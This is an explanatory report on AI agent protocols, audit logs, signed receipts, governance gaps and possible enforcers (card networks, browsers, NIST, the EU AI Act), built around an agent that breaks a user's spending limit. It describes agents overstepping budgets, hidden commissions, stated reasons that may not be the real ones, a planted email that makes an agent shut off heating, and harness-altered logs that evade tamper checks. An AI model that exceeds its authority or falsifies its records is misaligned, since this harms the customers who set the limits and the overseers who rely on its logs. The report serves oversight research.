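| Hash chain with an outside checkpoint | Whether anyone has changed the entries since the checkpoint | Whether they were true when written |
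| Receipt signed by the agent's own system | Which key signed this account of the action | Whether the account is true |
| Receipt signed by the receiving service | What the service said it received and did | Whether the service lied, and what happened elsewhere |

A correlation identifier is a label such as "trip-5c2a" that every agent copies into its log entries. The sample log entry in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) has one identifier for the whole job, one for the current task and one for the task that led to it. If the booking agent starts a new job number when it contacts the payment firm, the records no longer link the payment to the original job.

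OpenTelemetry, an open-source standard for following requests through software, records similar links along with timings. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) notes that the mainstream tracing platforms collect this information for debugging and monitoring. Kühlewind and Birkholz think existing web tracing could be a starting point, but it would also have to carry identity, delegation and authority.

In a hash chain, each log entry includes the hash of the one before, so changing an old entry breaks the links after it. The log's owner could still rewrite the entire chain undetected unless somebody else holds a recent hash to compare it with. *Agent Flight Recorder* covers designs that periodically store such a hash on a blockchain.

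A hash chain protects a false entry as well as a true one. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this on a coding agent's harness, the software that runs the agent and writes its log. They made the harness leave out the AI model's reply in 14 runs and invent a sentence in another 14. The hash chain passed verification in all 28 runs. They also examined 16 agent frameworks and found none that keeps a record an outsider can check without trusting the software that wrote it.

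Logs can be incomplete even when nobody tampers with them. SWE-agent, a widely used coding agent, accepts only one tool call at a time. When the model sent several at once, the software rejected the reply and logged neither the reply nor the rejection. This and one other kind of rejected call left gaps in the logs of 19 of its 28 runs with one model. The logs looked complete, and only a second record kept outside the agent revealed the gaps.

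Careful reading doesn't reliably reveal whether a log has been altered. Dai and colleagues made one change to a copy of each of 115 logs, then asked AI models and people to identify the altered copies. The model that was best at telling altered logs from clean ones flagged 49% of the altered logs and 5% of the clean ones. Human readers, deciding by majority among three, flagged 37% of the altered logs and 10% of the clean ones.

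Comparing the log with the independent record worked much better. That record covered the traffic between the harness and the model, the programs the agent started and the files it changed. In a test where the researchers fixed the comparison rules before the runs began, software found 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered logs. In an earlier test, it found 109 of 115 alterations but flagged 37 of 115 unaltered logs until the researchers allowed more exceptions. All the tests used coding tasks that lasted at most seven minutes and were run by a single operator. Companies that hand work to each other would have to agree on formats first, but the comparison could be simpler because each already sees the other's requests.

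A service that receives a request can also act as the independent witness. In *Verifiability-First Agents* (2025), software on the agent's side signs a receipt for each tool call, with hashes of the input and the result. Figuera's *Notarized Agents* (2026) argues that the receiving service should sign instead, because a compromised agent could falsify its own account. In Figuera's design, the payment firm would sign a receipt for the charge, encrypt it so that only the agent's owner could read it, and publish it in a public log. Dana's company could then find the receipt even if the travel firm had deleted all its records.

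The payment firm could still sign a false receipt or fail to issue one. The public log's operator could also return only ten of twenty receipts, and each of the ten would pass every check. Figuera suggests using several independent logs, or downloading a whole log and searching it directly. Neither method would reveal an action that no service had witnessed.

None of these methods shows why an agent did something. Suppose the booking agent logged that it exceeded the budget because Dana's attendance was essential. An intact log with a valid signature would prove that the model produced that explanation, but not that it was the real reason. If a hotel's agent had offered the booking agent a commission through an unlogged channel, every record could be authentic and the investigator would still miss the offer.

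### How five protocols compare

Kang and Diponegoro (2026), in *Governance Gaps in Agent Interoperability Protocols*, checked what five protocols offered as of June. They drew six requirements from theories of organisation, research on groups of agents, and standards for companies:

- **Membership:** rules for admitting and removing participants
- **Deliberation:** a structured way to challenge claims and respond
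- **Voting:** a way to combine participants' preferences
- **Dissent:** a guarantee that minority views stay in the decision record
- **Human escalation:** conditions and a mechanism for sending a decision to a person
- **Audit:** tamper-evident logs from which someone can reconstruct the decision

They read each specification and gave it two points for full support of a requirement, one for partial support and none if the requirement was absent. They didn't count features that developers could build on top of a specification. The table adds up the scores for the first four requirements, which all concern decisions by groups.

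| Protocol and purpose | Group decisions (of 8) | Human escalation (of 2) | Audit (of 2) | Total (of 12) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP: connects agents to tools | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| A2A: passes tasks between agents | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| ACP: structures negotiation between agents | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| ANP: routes messages between agents | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| ERC-8004: lists agents and their reputations on a blockchain | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

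The totals don't measure danger. Dana's trip didn't need a vote or a record of minority opinions, so a protocol could score zero on both and still handle the booking safely. ACP got its two points for roles in conversations and for negotiation, neither of which would have protected her budget.

The columns for human escalation and audit matter more for showing who is responsible. None of the five protocols earned a point for human escalation. MCP lets a server ask the user for information, but Kang and Diponegoro gave it no credit because it doesn't define when a decision must go to a person. A2A's pause for authorisation doesn't define this either.

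Kang and Diponegoro gave no protocol more than partial credit for audit. MCP got a point for keeping sessions and returning structured results, though its July version has since dropped sessions. ERC-8004 got a point because a blockchain keeps a history that is hard to alter. An optional A2A extension adds correlation identifiers, but Kang and Diponegoro gave no credit for them without a tamper-evident log.

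Another pair of readers might have scored some features differently, as Kang and Diponegoro acknowledge about the "partial" category. They expected the gaps to narrow within six to twelve months, mainly through A2A extensions, but by June they had found no extension for any of the six requirements.

### The costs of fuller records

A record detailed enough to trace the overcharge would also reveal a lot about Dana. Her requests could show where she is going, whom she is meeting and perhaps a medical need. Kühlewind and Birkholz warn that a shared identifier lets companies connect a person's activity across services. The chain of earlier agents also shows each company who took part before it, even if that company needs to know only who is asking now.

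One proposal is to keep the full text with the companies and put only a hash in the shared log. In a dispute, Dana's company can disclose the one message about the $800 limit, and the investigator can check it against the hash without seeing her other requests. The hash should cover the message plus some random data, because otherwise somebody could guess a short message by trying every likely amount. Even then, a log entry reveals that an interaction took place and when.

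Companies can also use a different identifier with each partner, or encrypt the shared one so that only an auditor can read it. Both make it harder to follow Dana from service to service, but an investigation then depends on having someone available and trustworthy who can match the identifiers.

Trade secrets raise a similar problem. A full log of the booking agent's work might expose the travel firm's discounts or how it ranks hotels. Tracing the limit doesn't require those details, because the important evidence is in the messages between companies. An investigator could establish that the booking agent received an $800 limit and asked for $1,150 without learning how it chose the hotel. The internal records would matter if the investigator needed to know whether the agent had favoured a hotel that paid commission, and the travel firm might then have to show them to an auditor in confidence.

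Logs can also leak working access tokens, so the IETF draft recommends storing an identifier or a hash of each token instead.

Deleting records early reduces all these risks, but companies need to keep them long enough for people to discover problems. If the travel firm deletes its messages after 30 days and Dana's company checks its card statement after 40, the payment firm's record of the charge may survive without the request that contained the limit. Companies could keep the few fields needed for disputes longer than the full conversations.

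Storage and computing are minor burdens by comparison. Each of Figuera's receipts is 467 bytes and takes about 0.45 milliseconds to create. A travel firm that handled 100,000 requests a day would produce about 47 megabytes of receipts and use about 45 seconds of processor time. That excludes the time to send them to a public log, which Figuera didn't measure. Nian and colleagues found that checking actions before they ran and recording them in a tamper-evident log added a median of 8.3 milliseconds. In Dai and colleagues' test, the independent record was 2.78 times the size of the logs it checked, though they calculated that 1.08 times would be enough.

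People have limited time to review records. Hospitals have kept audit logs that nobody reviewed while someone misused patients' records, and agents could produce far more entries. Giving people more to read may not help. When Dai and colleagues gave AI readers an independent record along with the agent's log, the readers were hardly any better at identifying what had gone wrong. Software that compared the two records did find the alterations, so companies could automate routine checks and send people only the mismatches. For example, software can easily flag a $1,150 charge against an $800 limit if the record includes both numbers.

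Companies may still not want to create the evidence. Figuera says no services have adopted the receipts so far, and that services have no inherent incentive to adopt them. In Dana's case, a signed receipt for the $800 limit would help her company get its money back, but the travel firm would have paid to produce evidence against itself.

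## Can market pressure make one agent protocol unavoidable?

Developers have largely settled on MCP for connecting agents to tools, and A2A, which passes tasks between agents, has absorbed a main rival. Companies are still competing over how an agent shows whom it acts for and what it may do. That information went missing when Dana's $800 limit became a $1,150 charge. Popularity alone probably won't decide which method wins. Browser makers and card networks have forced security standards on whole industries before, and card networks look best placed to do the same for agents, but only where an agent pays for something.

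### Who looks after the protocols

The Linux Foundation is a non-profit that hosts open-source projects for competing companies. Google gave it A2A in June 2025. That August, IBM merged its Agent Communication Protocol into A2A, and IBM engineers joined A2A's steering committee, according to *MCP vs A2A in 2026*. In December, the Linux Foundation created the Agentic AI Foundation as a separate home for agent projects. The founding announcement (Agentic AI Foundation, 2025) lists Anthropic's MCP; goose, a software agent from the payments company Block; and OpenAI's AGENTS.md, a file format for giving agents a project's instructions.

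A2A moved to the Agentic AI Foundation in August 2026. By October the foundation hosted ten projects, after Anthropic, OpenAI, Hugging Face and Alibaba had each contributed another (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026). The day it announced this, the foundation also reported 305 members, including the US standards agency NIST as an associate. DBTA's *The Linux Foundation Announces the Formation of the Agentic AI Foundation* lists the eight top-tier members: Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Block, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI.

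Shared ownership makes a protocol safer to adopt, because a company needn't fear that a competitor will change it to suit itself. *Agentic AI Momentum Report* (Boysel, 2026) found that no single company does most of the work on MCP, while several popular agent projects outside the foundation depend on a single company. The foundation published this report, which recommends joining a foundation, and the analysis measures who contributes work, not whose view prevails when contributors disagree.

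Membership in the Agentic AI Foundation doesn't show that a company's products conform to any standard. The foundation has launched a certification, but judging by the title of the Linux Foundation's *Agentic AI Foundation Launches MCPA Certification to Validate MCP Expertise*, it tests expertise. A buyer could use it to choose an engineer, but not to find out whether an agent respects spending limits.

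### Which protocols are rivals

Suppose Dana's assistant contacts a hotel to move her booking by a day. The hotel has to work out which agent is calling, whether Dana sent it, and whether it may change the booking or only view it. The request also needs a format the hotel can read, and there may be a fee to pay. Different protocols handle these tasks, so a hotel could use MCP, A2A and a payment protocol together.

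| Job | Protocols | State of competition |
|---|---|---|
| Connect an agent to tools | MCP | Largely settled |
| Pass a task to another agent | A2A, Agent Network Protocol | Mostly settled on A2A |
| Find a suitable agent | Agent Cards, Agentic Resource Discovery, AGNTCY, DAWN, AID | Open, with much overlap |
| Show which agent is calling | Web Bot Auth, Trusted Agent Protocol | Overlapping |
| Show what the customer allows | Poppy, PACT | Direct rivals |
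| Shop and pay | Universal Commerce Protocol, Agentic Commerce Protocol | Overlapping |

Edwards (2026), in *Mapping the Agentic AI Protocol Stack*, likewise judges that communication and tool access have largely converged, and that identity and delegation are the least settled. Edwards runs two companies in the identity business, which gives him a reason to describe that field as unsettled, but the list of competitors supports his view.

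On 6 October 2026, Sierra, which makes customer-service agents, and Meta announced the Personal Agent Protocol, known as Poppy. The same day, Decagon and Instinct announced PACT. Either protocol would let a business see which customer sent an agent and what that customer has allowed it to do. poppy.md's *Poppy vs MCP, A2A, UCP, ACP, TAP*, an independent comparison, says PACT has since become an input to Poppy's working group, "at least on paper". Poppy's first draft specification came out three days after its launch, so its early backers supported it before they had a specification to build from.

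Companies also have commercial reasons to compete to control discovery. Branscombe (2026) points out in *The protocol proliferation problem* that whoever controls how agents find services can influence which ones they find. David Mooter, an analyst at Forrester, told Branscombe that organisations were in "a land grab". In April, *The Emerging Agent Discovery Stack* found no agreement on one discovery protocol. It was published by Agent Community, which maintains AID, one of the candidates. Agentic Resource Discovery, written by staff at Microsoft, Google and Hugging Face, came out in the summer.

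The IETF might have settled some of this, but its participants don't agree on what to standardise. Forkast describes DAWN, a proposal to find agents through the internet's domain name system, whose backers include Huawei, Nokia and Deutsche Telekom. A second proposal would have covered how agents communicate with each other, with tools and with people. Rosenberg and Jennings (2026) had written up requirements for it as individuals in *Framework, Use Cases and Requirements for AI Agent Protocol*. Forkast reports that participants rejected the second proposal's scope by 124 to 38, though they saw a need for a common language.

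In commerce, PYMNTS's *The Alphabet Soup of Agentic Standards* (2026) advises merchants not to wait for a winner because there probably won't be one. Two surviving protocols would not be a safety problem if both carried a spending limit and required sellers to respect it. If only one did, a seller who disliked the limit could support the other.

Spending limits face the same obstacle as HL7 version 3. Adopters gain little right away, and a limit may even lose the seller a sale.

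### What the adoption figures count

veda.ng, a website that audited both protocols in August 2026, counted downloads of their software development kits over 30 days and looked for public Agent Cards on 28 major websites. Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales (2026), in *We Have All the Cards*, searched much more widely, checking 36.1 million internet domains. The table combines their counts with the supporters' figures.

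| Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| 305 members of the Agentic AI Foundation | Supporters |
| More than 150 organisations backing A2A | Supporters |
| 328 million downloads of MCP's Python kit in 30 days | Downloads, many of them automatic |
| 14 million downloads of A2A's Python kit in 30 days | Downloads, many of them automatic |
| 310 Agent Cards on 36.1 million domains | Agents advertised to the public |
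| No Agent Cards on 28 major websites | Agents advertised to the public |

None of these figures measures completed handoffs. A company's build system may download the same kit every time an engineer changes the code, and some products include MCP's kit whether or not the customer uses it. Still, a 23-fold gap between two Python kits is too large to ignore. veda.ng's figure of 803 JavaScript downloads for A2A is best left out because it is for a package called "a2a", which is not the name of A2A's official JavaScript kit.

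The number of supporters is an even weaker measure of use. *MCP vs A2A in 2026* reports that A2A had more than 150 partner organisations in July 2025, and A2A Protocol gave the same round figure 13 months later. In February A2A had about 40% as many stars as MCP on GitHub, where programmers use stars to bookmark projects they like. By August it had about 4% as many Python downloads as MCP.

The 310 cards come to about one for every 116,000 domains searched. Companies can also run A2A among themselves without publishing a card, and A2A Protocol says the protocol is used in supply chains and financial services, but gives no numbers. veda.ng suggests that firms stay private because a public agent gives attackers something new to attack, and because a company that wants customers to use its own assistant may not want other firms' agents connecting to its systems.

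A company without an Agent Card therefore loses little today, since hardly any strangers' agents are looking for one. MCP is harder for a software maker to do without if its customers expect their agents to connect to its product. But MCP makes authorisation optional, so the software maker can satisfy those customers with a server that has none, and the market doesn't necessarily push it to connect safely.

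### The Interoperable Context group

OpenAI, Notion, Microsoft and NVIDIA have founded a group to make it easier to switch between AI products. Their letter, published by Interoperable Context and last updated on 7 December 2026, says that customers should be able to take their "context" with them, such as documents, instructions, skills and knowledge bases that several agents share. An engineering team could then try a new coding agent without explaining its whole codebase again.

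The founders commit to adopting and extending existing standards and developing new ones where none exist. They name MCP, AGENTS.md, Agent Skills and Agent Plugins as foundations, but not A2A. The four founders do not include Anthropic, which created MCP, or Google.

According to the letter, users and platforms may reasonably expect some data to stay private within an agent or its host, including conversation histories, memories, personalisation and other internal states. Providers may also protect proprietary information about their models. There are good privacy reasons for this, but the exempt data may make a customer reluctant to leave. An assistant that has worked with Dana for two years may have learned that she never takes the last flight home. If that counts as a "memory", she may have to teach it to the next assistant, much as a hospital that changes vendors may struggle to transfer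 its old records.

The commitment has no deadline, test or penalty, and the letter doesn't cover who authorised a task or what limits came with it. Even if all four companies keep the commitment, two agents could share Dana's documents perfectly and still lose her spending limit.

### How browsers enforced Certificate Transparency

When someone opens a bank's website, the site presents a certificate, a file that links the site's name to a cryptographic key. Companies called certificate authorities sign these files. Browsers trust many authorities, and for years any of them could issue a certificate for any website without the website's owner finding out.

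In 2011 an intruder broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, and created more than 500 false certificates. Somebody used a false certificate for Google's sites to intercept the traffic of people in Iran. The security firm Fox-IT later counted about 300,000 affected internet addresses. DigiNotar had noticed the break-in by July but didn't tell the public. The false certificate became publicly known in late August, after a Gmail user in Iran saw a warning in Google's Chrome browser.

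Ben Laurie, Adam Langley and Emilia Kasper of Google published a remedy in 2013 as an experimental internet specification, RFC 6962. It works roughly like this:

1. Before issuing a certificate, the authority sends a near-final copy to public logs.
2. Each log returns a signed timestamp, which is a promise to publish the entry, usually within a day.
3. The authority puts the timestamps in the certificate.
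4. The browser checks them each time someone visits the site, and refuses to connect normally if they are missing.
5. The site's owner, or anyone else, watches the logs for certificates that the owner didn't order.

Linked hashes reveal deleted or altered entries, but a log's operator could still show different versions to different people, so outsiders need to compare the versions they see.

A certificate authority gains little from helping strangers find its mistakes. Figuera saw the same difficulty with signed receipts for agents' actions. Browser makers overcame it for certificates by requiring them to be logged before browsers would trust them. From 2015, Chrome withheld the special display for "extended validation" certificates, an expensive type with extra identity checks, unless they had timestamps from the logs. It extended the requirement to all public certificates issued after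 April 2018. Apple followed later that year, and Firefox's desktop version in 2025. Chrome had roughly 60% of web use in 2018, so certificates from an authority that refused would have produced a warning for most visitors.

In September 2015 Google found a certificate for google.com in the logs that it had never requested. Symantec, one of the largest authorities, had issued it through its Thawte brand, and said that employees had been running a test. Symantec first reported 23 such test certificates. Google quickly found more in the logs, and Symantec raised its count to 164 certificates covering 76 real domains, plus 2,458 for unregistered domains.

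In January 2017 the security researcher Andrew Ayer found more improper Symantec certificates in the logs. Google then investigated and found wider problems with companies that Symantec had allowed to check applicants on its behalf. Google said at least 30,000 certificates were doubtful. Symantec said only 127 had been wrongly issued and called Google's statements exaggerated. By October 2018 Chrome had stopped trusting all certificates from Symantec's old system, and Symantec had sold its certificate business to a competitor, DigiCert.

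Public certificate logs still work only if someone checks them. Between February 2024 and August 2025, Fina, a Croatian certificate authority, issued 12 unauthorised certificates for 1.1.1.1, the address of a widely used service run by the internet company Cloudflare. The certificates appeared in public logs, but nobody raised the alarm until September 2025. Cloudflare, which operates a log and sells alerts about new certificates, admitted that it should have noticed sooner. It found no evidence of misuse.

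Certificate Transparency is a strong example of a voluntary standard that became unavoidable and had an enforcer. Its effect on harm is harder to measure because nobody knows how many attacks it deterred. It did reveal careless practices that the certificate authorities' auditors had missed, and it helped browsers act on them.

### How card networks enforce a security standard

The Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard sets rules for how companies protect card details. For instance, they must not keep the security code after a payment, and they must control and log access to card numbers. The first version appeared in 2004. Two years later American Express, Discover, JCB, Mastercard and Visa set up a council to maintain the standard, but the networks enforce it themselves.

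Suppose a chain of garden centres accepts Visa. It has a contract with a bank that processes its card payments, and the bank has a contract with Visa. Visa's rules make the bank responsible for its merchants' compliance, and the bank's contract passes that duty to the chain, along with any penalties. If the chain refuses to comply, the bank can stop processing its payments, and the chain will have trouble finding another bank because they all follow the same Visa rules.

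Visa requires an annual on-site assessment for merchants with more than six million Visa transactions a year. Most smaller merchants assess themselves with a questionnaire. In late 2006 Visa announced fines of $5,000 to $25,000 a month for banks whose largest merchants hadn't shown compliance by a deadline. It also set aside $20 million to reward banks whose merchants had shown compliance. By Visa's count, compliance among its largest US merchants rose from 12% early in 2006 to 77% at the end of 2007.

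A breach can cost far more. After criminals stole card data from the shoe and clothing retailer Genesco in 2010, Visa collected about $13.3 million from Genesco's two banks, which recovered it from Genesco. Only $10,000 of that was fines for breaking the standard, and the rest was to compensate the banks that had issued the cards. Genesco sued Visa, denying that it had broken the rules, and the two companies settled.

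Some states have put parts of the standard into law. A 2007 Minnesota law forbids merchants to keep certain card data and makes violators pay banks' costs after a breach. Nevada went further in 2009 by requiring businesses that accept cards to follow the "current version" of the standard. A private council can therefore change legal duties in Nevada by publishing an update. Federal agencies avoid this by naming a fixed edition. Washington's 2010 law makes some large businesses liable for the cost of replacing cards, but protects those that had recently passed an assessment.

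It is much less clear that compliance prevents breaches. The payment processor Heartland had passed its assessment before a 2008 breach that exposed about 130 million cards. The retailer Target was certified as compliant in September 2013, two months before thieves began taking data on 40 million cards. Visa said in 2009 that no breached company had yet been found compliant at the time of its breach. That claim is hard to disprove, because an investigator who knows that thieves got in has good reason to keep looking until a gap turns up.

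Compliance also lapses between assessments. Verizon, whose security business assesses companies against the standard, reported that only 27.9% were fully compliant when checked midway between assessments in 2019. At that rate, about 72% of breached companies would be non-compliant even if the standard did nothing to prevent breaches. In a 2011 Ponemon Institute survey, 64% of compliant organisations reported no card-data breach in two years, compared with 38% of the others. But compliant firms may be more careful about security in general, and the survey's sponsor, Imperva, sold security products.

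The networks have better evidence for a different rule. From October 2015, if a criminal used a counterfeit card in a US shop, the loss generally fell on the shop's side or the card issuer's, whichever hadn't adopted chip technology. Visa reported that counterfeit fraud at merchants with chip readers had fallen by 76% by the end of 2018. Total fraud didn't fall by that much, because some criminals moved to online fraud, which chips don't prevent. Nobody had to audit a shop's whole security system to apply the rule, since the payment record showed whether the shop had read the chip.

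### Who could be the gatekeeper for agents?

A gatekeeper for agents would need the power to exclude a company that breaks the rule, a way to detect violations, and a reason to act on them. The table applies these tests to the Boston trip.

| Possible gatekeeper | Power to exclude | Could it see the broken limit? | Interest in acting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model providers | Moderate | Sometimes, in text that their own model reads | Mixed |
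| Cloud platforms | Moderate to strong | Only in traffic they can inspect | Weak to mixed |
| Card networks | Strong for card payments | Yes, if a signed mandate reaches them | Strong |
| Large buyers | Strong over their suppliers | Yes, for their own jobs | Strong |

Model providers such as Anthropic and OpenAI can close a customer's account or remove a service from their products. If the travel firm's booking agent runs on one of their models, the provider could in principle see that the agent received an $800 limit but asked for $1,150. But the payment agent may run on another company's model, and business customers often don't want providers to examine their data. A travel firm that lost access could also switch to another provider's model. Providers want to avoid scandals, but they also earn more when agents connect to more services.

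Cloud platforms could make safe handoffs the default. Google, Amazon and Microsoft have built A2A into their agent services, according to A2A Protocol, and could refuse to forward payment requests without a limit. But that would turn away paying customers, who could run their agents elsewhere. Cloudflare filters traffic for many websites and can block agents that don't identify themselves. Its Web Bot Auth is the most downloaded of the identity projects that Edwards compared. It shows which agent is calling, but not whom the agent acts for or what that person authorised.

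Card networks pass all three tests for payments. The travel firm can't easily do without cards, and the networks and banks already handle disputes over charges. Visa also developed the Trusted Agent Protocol with Cloudflare. AP2 shares payment mandates with the card networks, so a network could require a valid mandate for every purchase by an agent, or make the side that didn't support mandates pay when a customer disputes a charge. That would be close to the chip rule, and the network wouldn't have to judge whether the hotel was a sensible choice.

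A card network has this power only over the payments it handles. It couldn't have stopped the agent that ordered the heating turned off in an occupied block, because the price of the job wasn't the problem. Companies also pay each other by invoice and bank transfer, especially for large orders.

Large buyers can set wider rules because they can write anything into a contract. In 2002 Walmart told its suppliers to exchange orders and invoices over the internet using a standard called AS2, and its size helped make AS2 common in retail. In 2003 it asked its 100 largest suppliers to put radio tags on pallets and cases by January 2005. Many suppliers saw that they would bear costs while Walmart benefited, so they did as little as they could, and the programme faded. A buyer as large as Walmart could probably get its suppliers' agents to accept a spending limit. It would have less success demanding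 detailed logs that suppliers paid for and only Walmart used. Dana's employer may be too small to demand either.

### Could gatekeepers entrench themselves?

A company that can exclude others for breaking a safety rule can also exclude them for competing with it. RetailWire raises this concern about OpenAI's Agentic Commerce Protocol, saying that protocol control "has consistently translated into structural power". OpenAI decides which products its assistant shows and on what terms merchants take part, so a merchant could follow every published rule and still depend on OpenAI's goodwill. Epic and its competitor Particle Health are already in court over whether Epic, the dominant company, cut off Particle's customers to protect privacy or its own sales.

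The history of Certificate Transparency gives this objection some support. Google wrote the specification, ran several of the logs and owned the browser that enforced it. Until 2022 Chrome required at least one timestamp from a log that Google operated. Google also announced its own certificate authority in January 2017, two months before it proposed to restrict Symantec's certificates.

Yet Google's enforcement didn't keep new certificate authorities out of the market. Let's Encrypt, a non-profit that began issuing free certificates in 2015, has become the largest authority by number of certificates. It could comply automatically because submitting a certificate to a log takes very little computation. The evidence against Symantec was in public logs, so Mozilla and Apple could examine it and decide for themselves. Both also stopped trusting Symantec's old certificates. Genesco had no such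 public record when Visa collected money from it, and had to go to court to argue its case.

A gatekeeper for agents could copy the more open arrangement. If a card network refused a $1,150 charge, it could give both companies the signed $800 mandate and the rule it had applied, and let an outside body hear any appeal. It could also accept mandates from any protocol, provided they state the amount in a form the network can check. Accepting only its own format would be much harder to justify, since Dana is equally protected whichever company designed the format.

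## Which laws and regulators could make agent protocols binding?

No US or EU law requires companies to use MCP or A2A, and no current effort is likely to change that soon. The US government's work on agent standards is voluntary. The EU's logging duties for high-risk AI start in December 2027 and cover each company's own system, not what it passes to another company. Courts can already make a company pay for a careless handoff, but only after someone has been harmed. Finance comes closest to what Dana needed, because some of its older rules require firms to enforce a limit or record how an order moved between them.

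### NIST's work on agents

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) writes standards and guidance, but it generally can't order private companies to follow them. On 17 February 2026, NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* set out plans to help industry write agent standards, support open-source protocols and advance research on agents' security and identity.

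The acting head of NIST's AI centre defended the voluntary approach at a summit in India that month. According to Digital Watch's *U.S. AI Standards Shaping the Future of Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2026), he said brake lights are red because industry agreed on it, not because of a government mandate. But a federal safety standard has required red brake lights on new American cars since the late 1960s. Its first version relied heavily on standards the car industry had already written, so brake lights are a better example of a voluntary standard that a government later made binding.

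NIST's identity project covers many of the questions that the Boston trip raised. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a draft for public comment, asks how an agent can prove its authority for a specific action and how to handle delegated authority. It also asks how agents can keep tamper-proof logs of their actions and intent, and how to tie each action to a person's approval.

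NIST plans to produce a practice guide with examples built in its laboratories from products already on sale. The draft lists MCP among the standards under consideration, but not A2A. It focuses on agents inside an organisation and leaves external agents from untrusted sources for possible later work. The first guide might therefore help Dana's company control its own assistant, but not deal with a travel firm's agent.

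In NIST's *Back to the Future*, published in August, Fisher and Galluzzo recommend giving each agent its own credentials, tied to the person or system that operates it. If an agent uses a person's password instead, the log makes its actions look like that person's. They also recommend short-lived, narrow permissions, and mention transaction tokens as a way to reduce authority as it passes along a chain. They warn against asking people for too many approvals, because users who see constant requests learn to click "allow" without reading. NIST published a second article, Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026), in October. Both are blog posts and create no legal duties.

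Other federal guidance covers agents that misbehave. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) contains ten voluntary practices, including keeping evidence, contacting affected parties and notifying the government. The practices are mainly for organisations that train or evaluate very capable agents, though they may also apply to organisations that deploy such agents.

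The definition of an incident would probably exclude both the Boston overcharge and the heating shut-off that a neighbour caused with a planted email. It covers significant actions that break controls set by the agent's own operator, but Dana's $800 limit came from a customer. It also excludes anything an attacker directed the agent to do.

The National Security Agency has separately warned about hidden chains of delegation and scattered logs, according to *What the NSA Agentic AI Advisory Actually Requires*, an article from the authorisation software company Permit.io. The article also describes how a user's limits can be lost, as they were in the Boston trip. Although the article's title says "Requires", the advisory is not binding.

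A voluntary standard can bind companies only if someone with legal power adopts it. A Texas law that took effect in January 2026 does this indirectly, by offering some legal protection to companies that choose to follow a standard. A company that finds its own violation through an internal review can avoid liability if it substantially follows the latest version of NIST's profile for generative AI or another recognised framework.

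National Law Review's *NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) predicts that the agent work will become "effectively mandatory" through contracts and lawsuits. It notes that NIST's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework appeared in executive orders, state laws and federal purchasing within 18 months. However, that framework mostly describes how organisations should manage risk, so a company can follow it without changing the messages between agents. The article also expects guidance for particular sectors by the end of 2026 and regulations in 2027. In health care, the clearest sign of this so far is that ONC's October rule mentions MCP, though it does not require it.

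### The EU's logging duties

Most duties in the EU's AI Act apply to "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants, assess people's credit or control safety functions in lifts. An assistant that books business trips wouldn't normally count as high-risk.

Article 12 requires a high-risk system to be able to log events automatically throughout its life. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial changes to the system, and monitor how it works in use, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-Keeping*. The provider, usually the company that developed the system, must keep the logs for at least six months. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs* says this duty applies only "to the extent such logs are under their control". Organisations that use the system must also keep its logs for at least six months, according to the compliance guide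 *Record keeping*.

Suppose an employer's agent sends job applications to a screening company's agent and tells it to ignore career breaks. The screening agent loses the instruction and rejects a woman who spent two years caring for her father. The EU AI Act classes the screening system as high-risk, so the system must keep a log. But the Act doesn't specify that the log must contain the employer's instruction, or that the two companies must use a common identifier. It lists exact log contents only for systems that identify people remotely, for example from their faces.

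One provision does cover dealings between companies. It requires a company that supplies a tool or service for use in a high-risk system to agree in writing with the system's provider on the information and technical access the provider needs. The screening company could use such an agreement to get handoff records from its suppliers. The Act leaves the details to the companies and largely exempts free open-source tools.

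None of these logging duties applies yet. They were due to start for most high-risk systems on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the AI Omnibus, took effect six days earlier. The new date is 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as those for hiring and credit (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*), and 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 12*). The delay covers sections 1 to 3 of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*), which contain all the logging duties described here. Other parts of the Act still apply, and National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) warns companies not to treat the amendment as a general pause.

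### How a harmonised standard could add detail

Article 12 is short, and the EU relies on technical standards for the practical details of such requirements. The European Commission asks the European standards bodies to write a standard. If the Commission accepts the result, it publishes a reference in the EU's Official Journal, and the document becomes a harmonised standard. A provider that follows it gets a "presumption of conformity", meaning that authorities assume the system meets the legal requirements the standard covers unless they have evidence that it doesn't.

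A provider may still prove compliance another way, but this takes more work and carries more risk because the provider has to persuade an authority that its own method is good enough. A harmonised standard is therefore voluntary in law but can be hard to avoid, like ONC's certificate for health records.

The drafts closest to agent handoffs are ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard on AI system logging, and prEN 18229-1, a European standard on logging, transparency and human oversight. Both concern what an AI system should record about its own operation, but neither sets a format that one company's agent must use to pass a limit to another's. To make A2A or a similar protocol part of EU compliance, the standards bodies would have to write or adopt such a format and the Commission would have to accept it. Even then, the presumption of conformity would matter only to makers of high-risk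 systems.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump, but its commitments are voluntary. The administration now uses "super intelligence" as its name for all AI, as Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (2026).

Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors.

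The reported terms don't mention records of agent handoffs. An auditor might examine such records if the January standards require a company to log what its own agents do. For example, the auditor could check whether an OpenAI agent that orders office supplies stays within the budget an employee gave it. But neither the travel firm nor the payment firm in the Boston trip would have signed the accord, so an auditor would see records from at most one side of the handoff.

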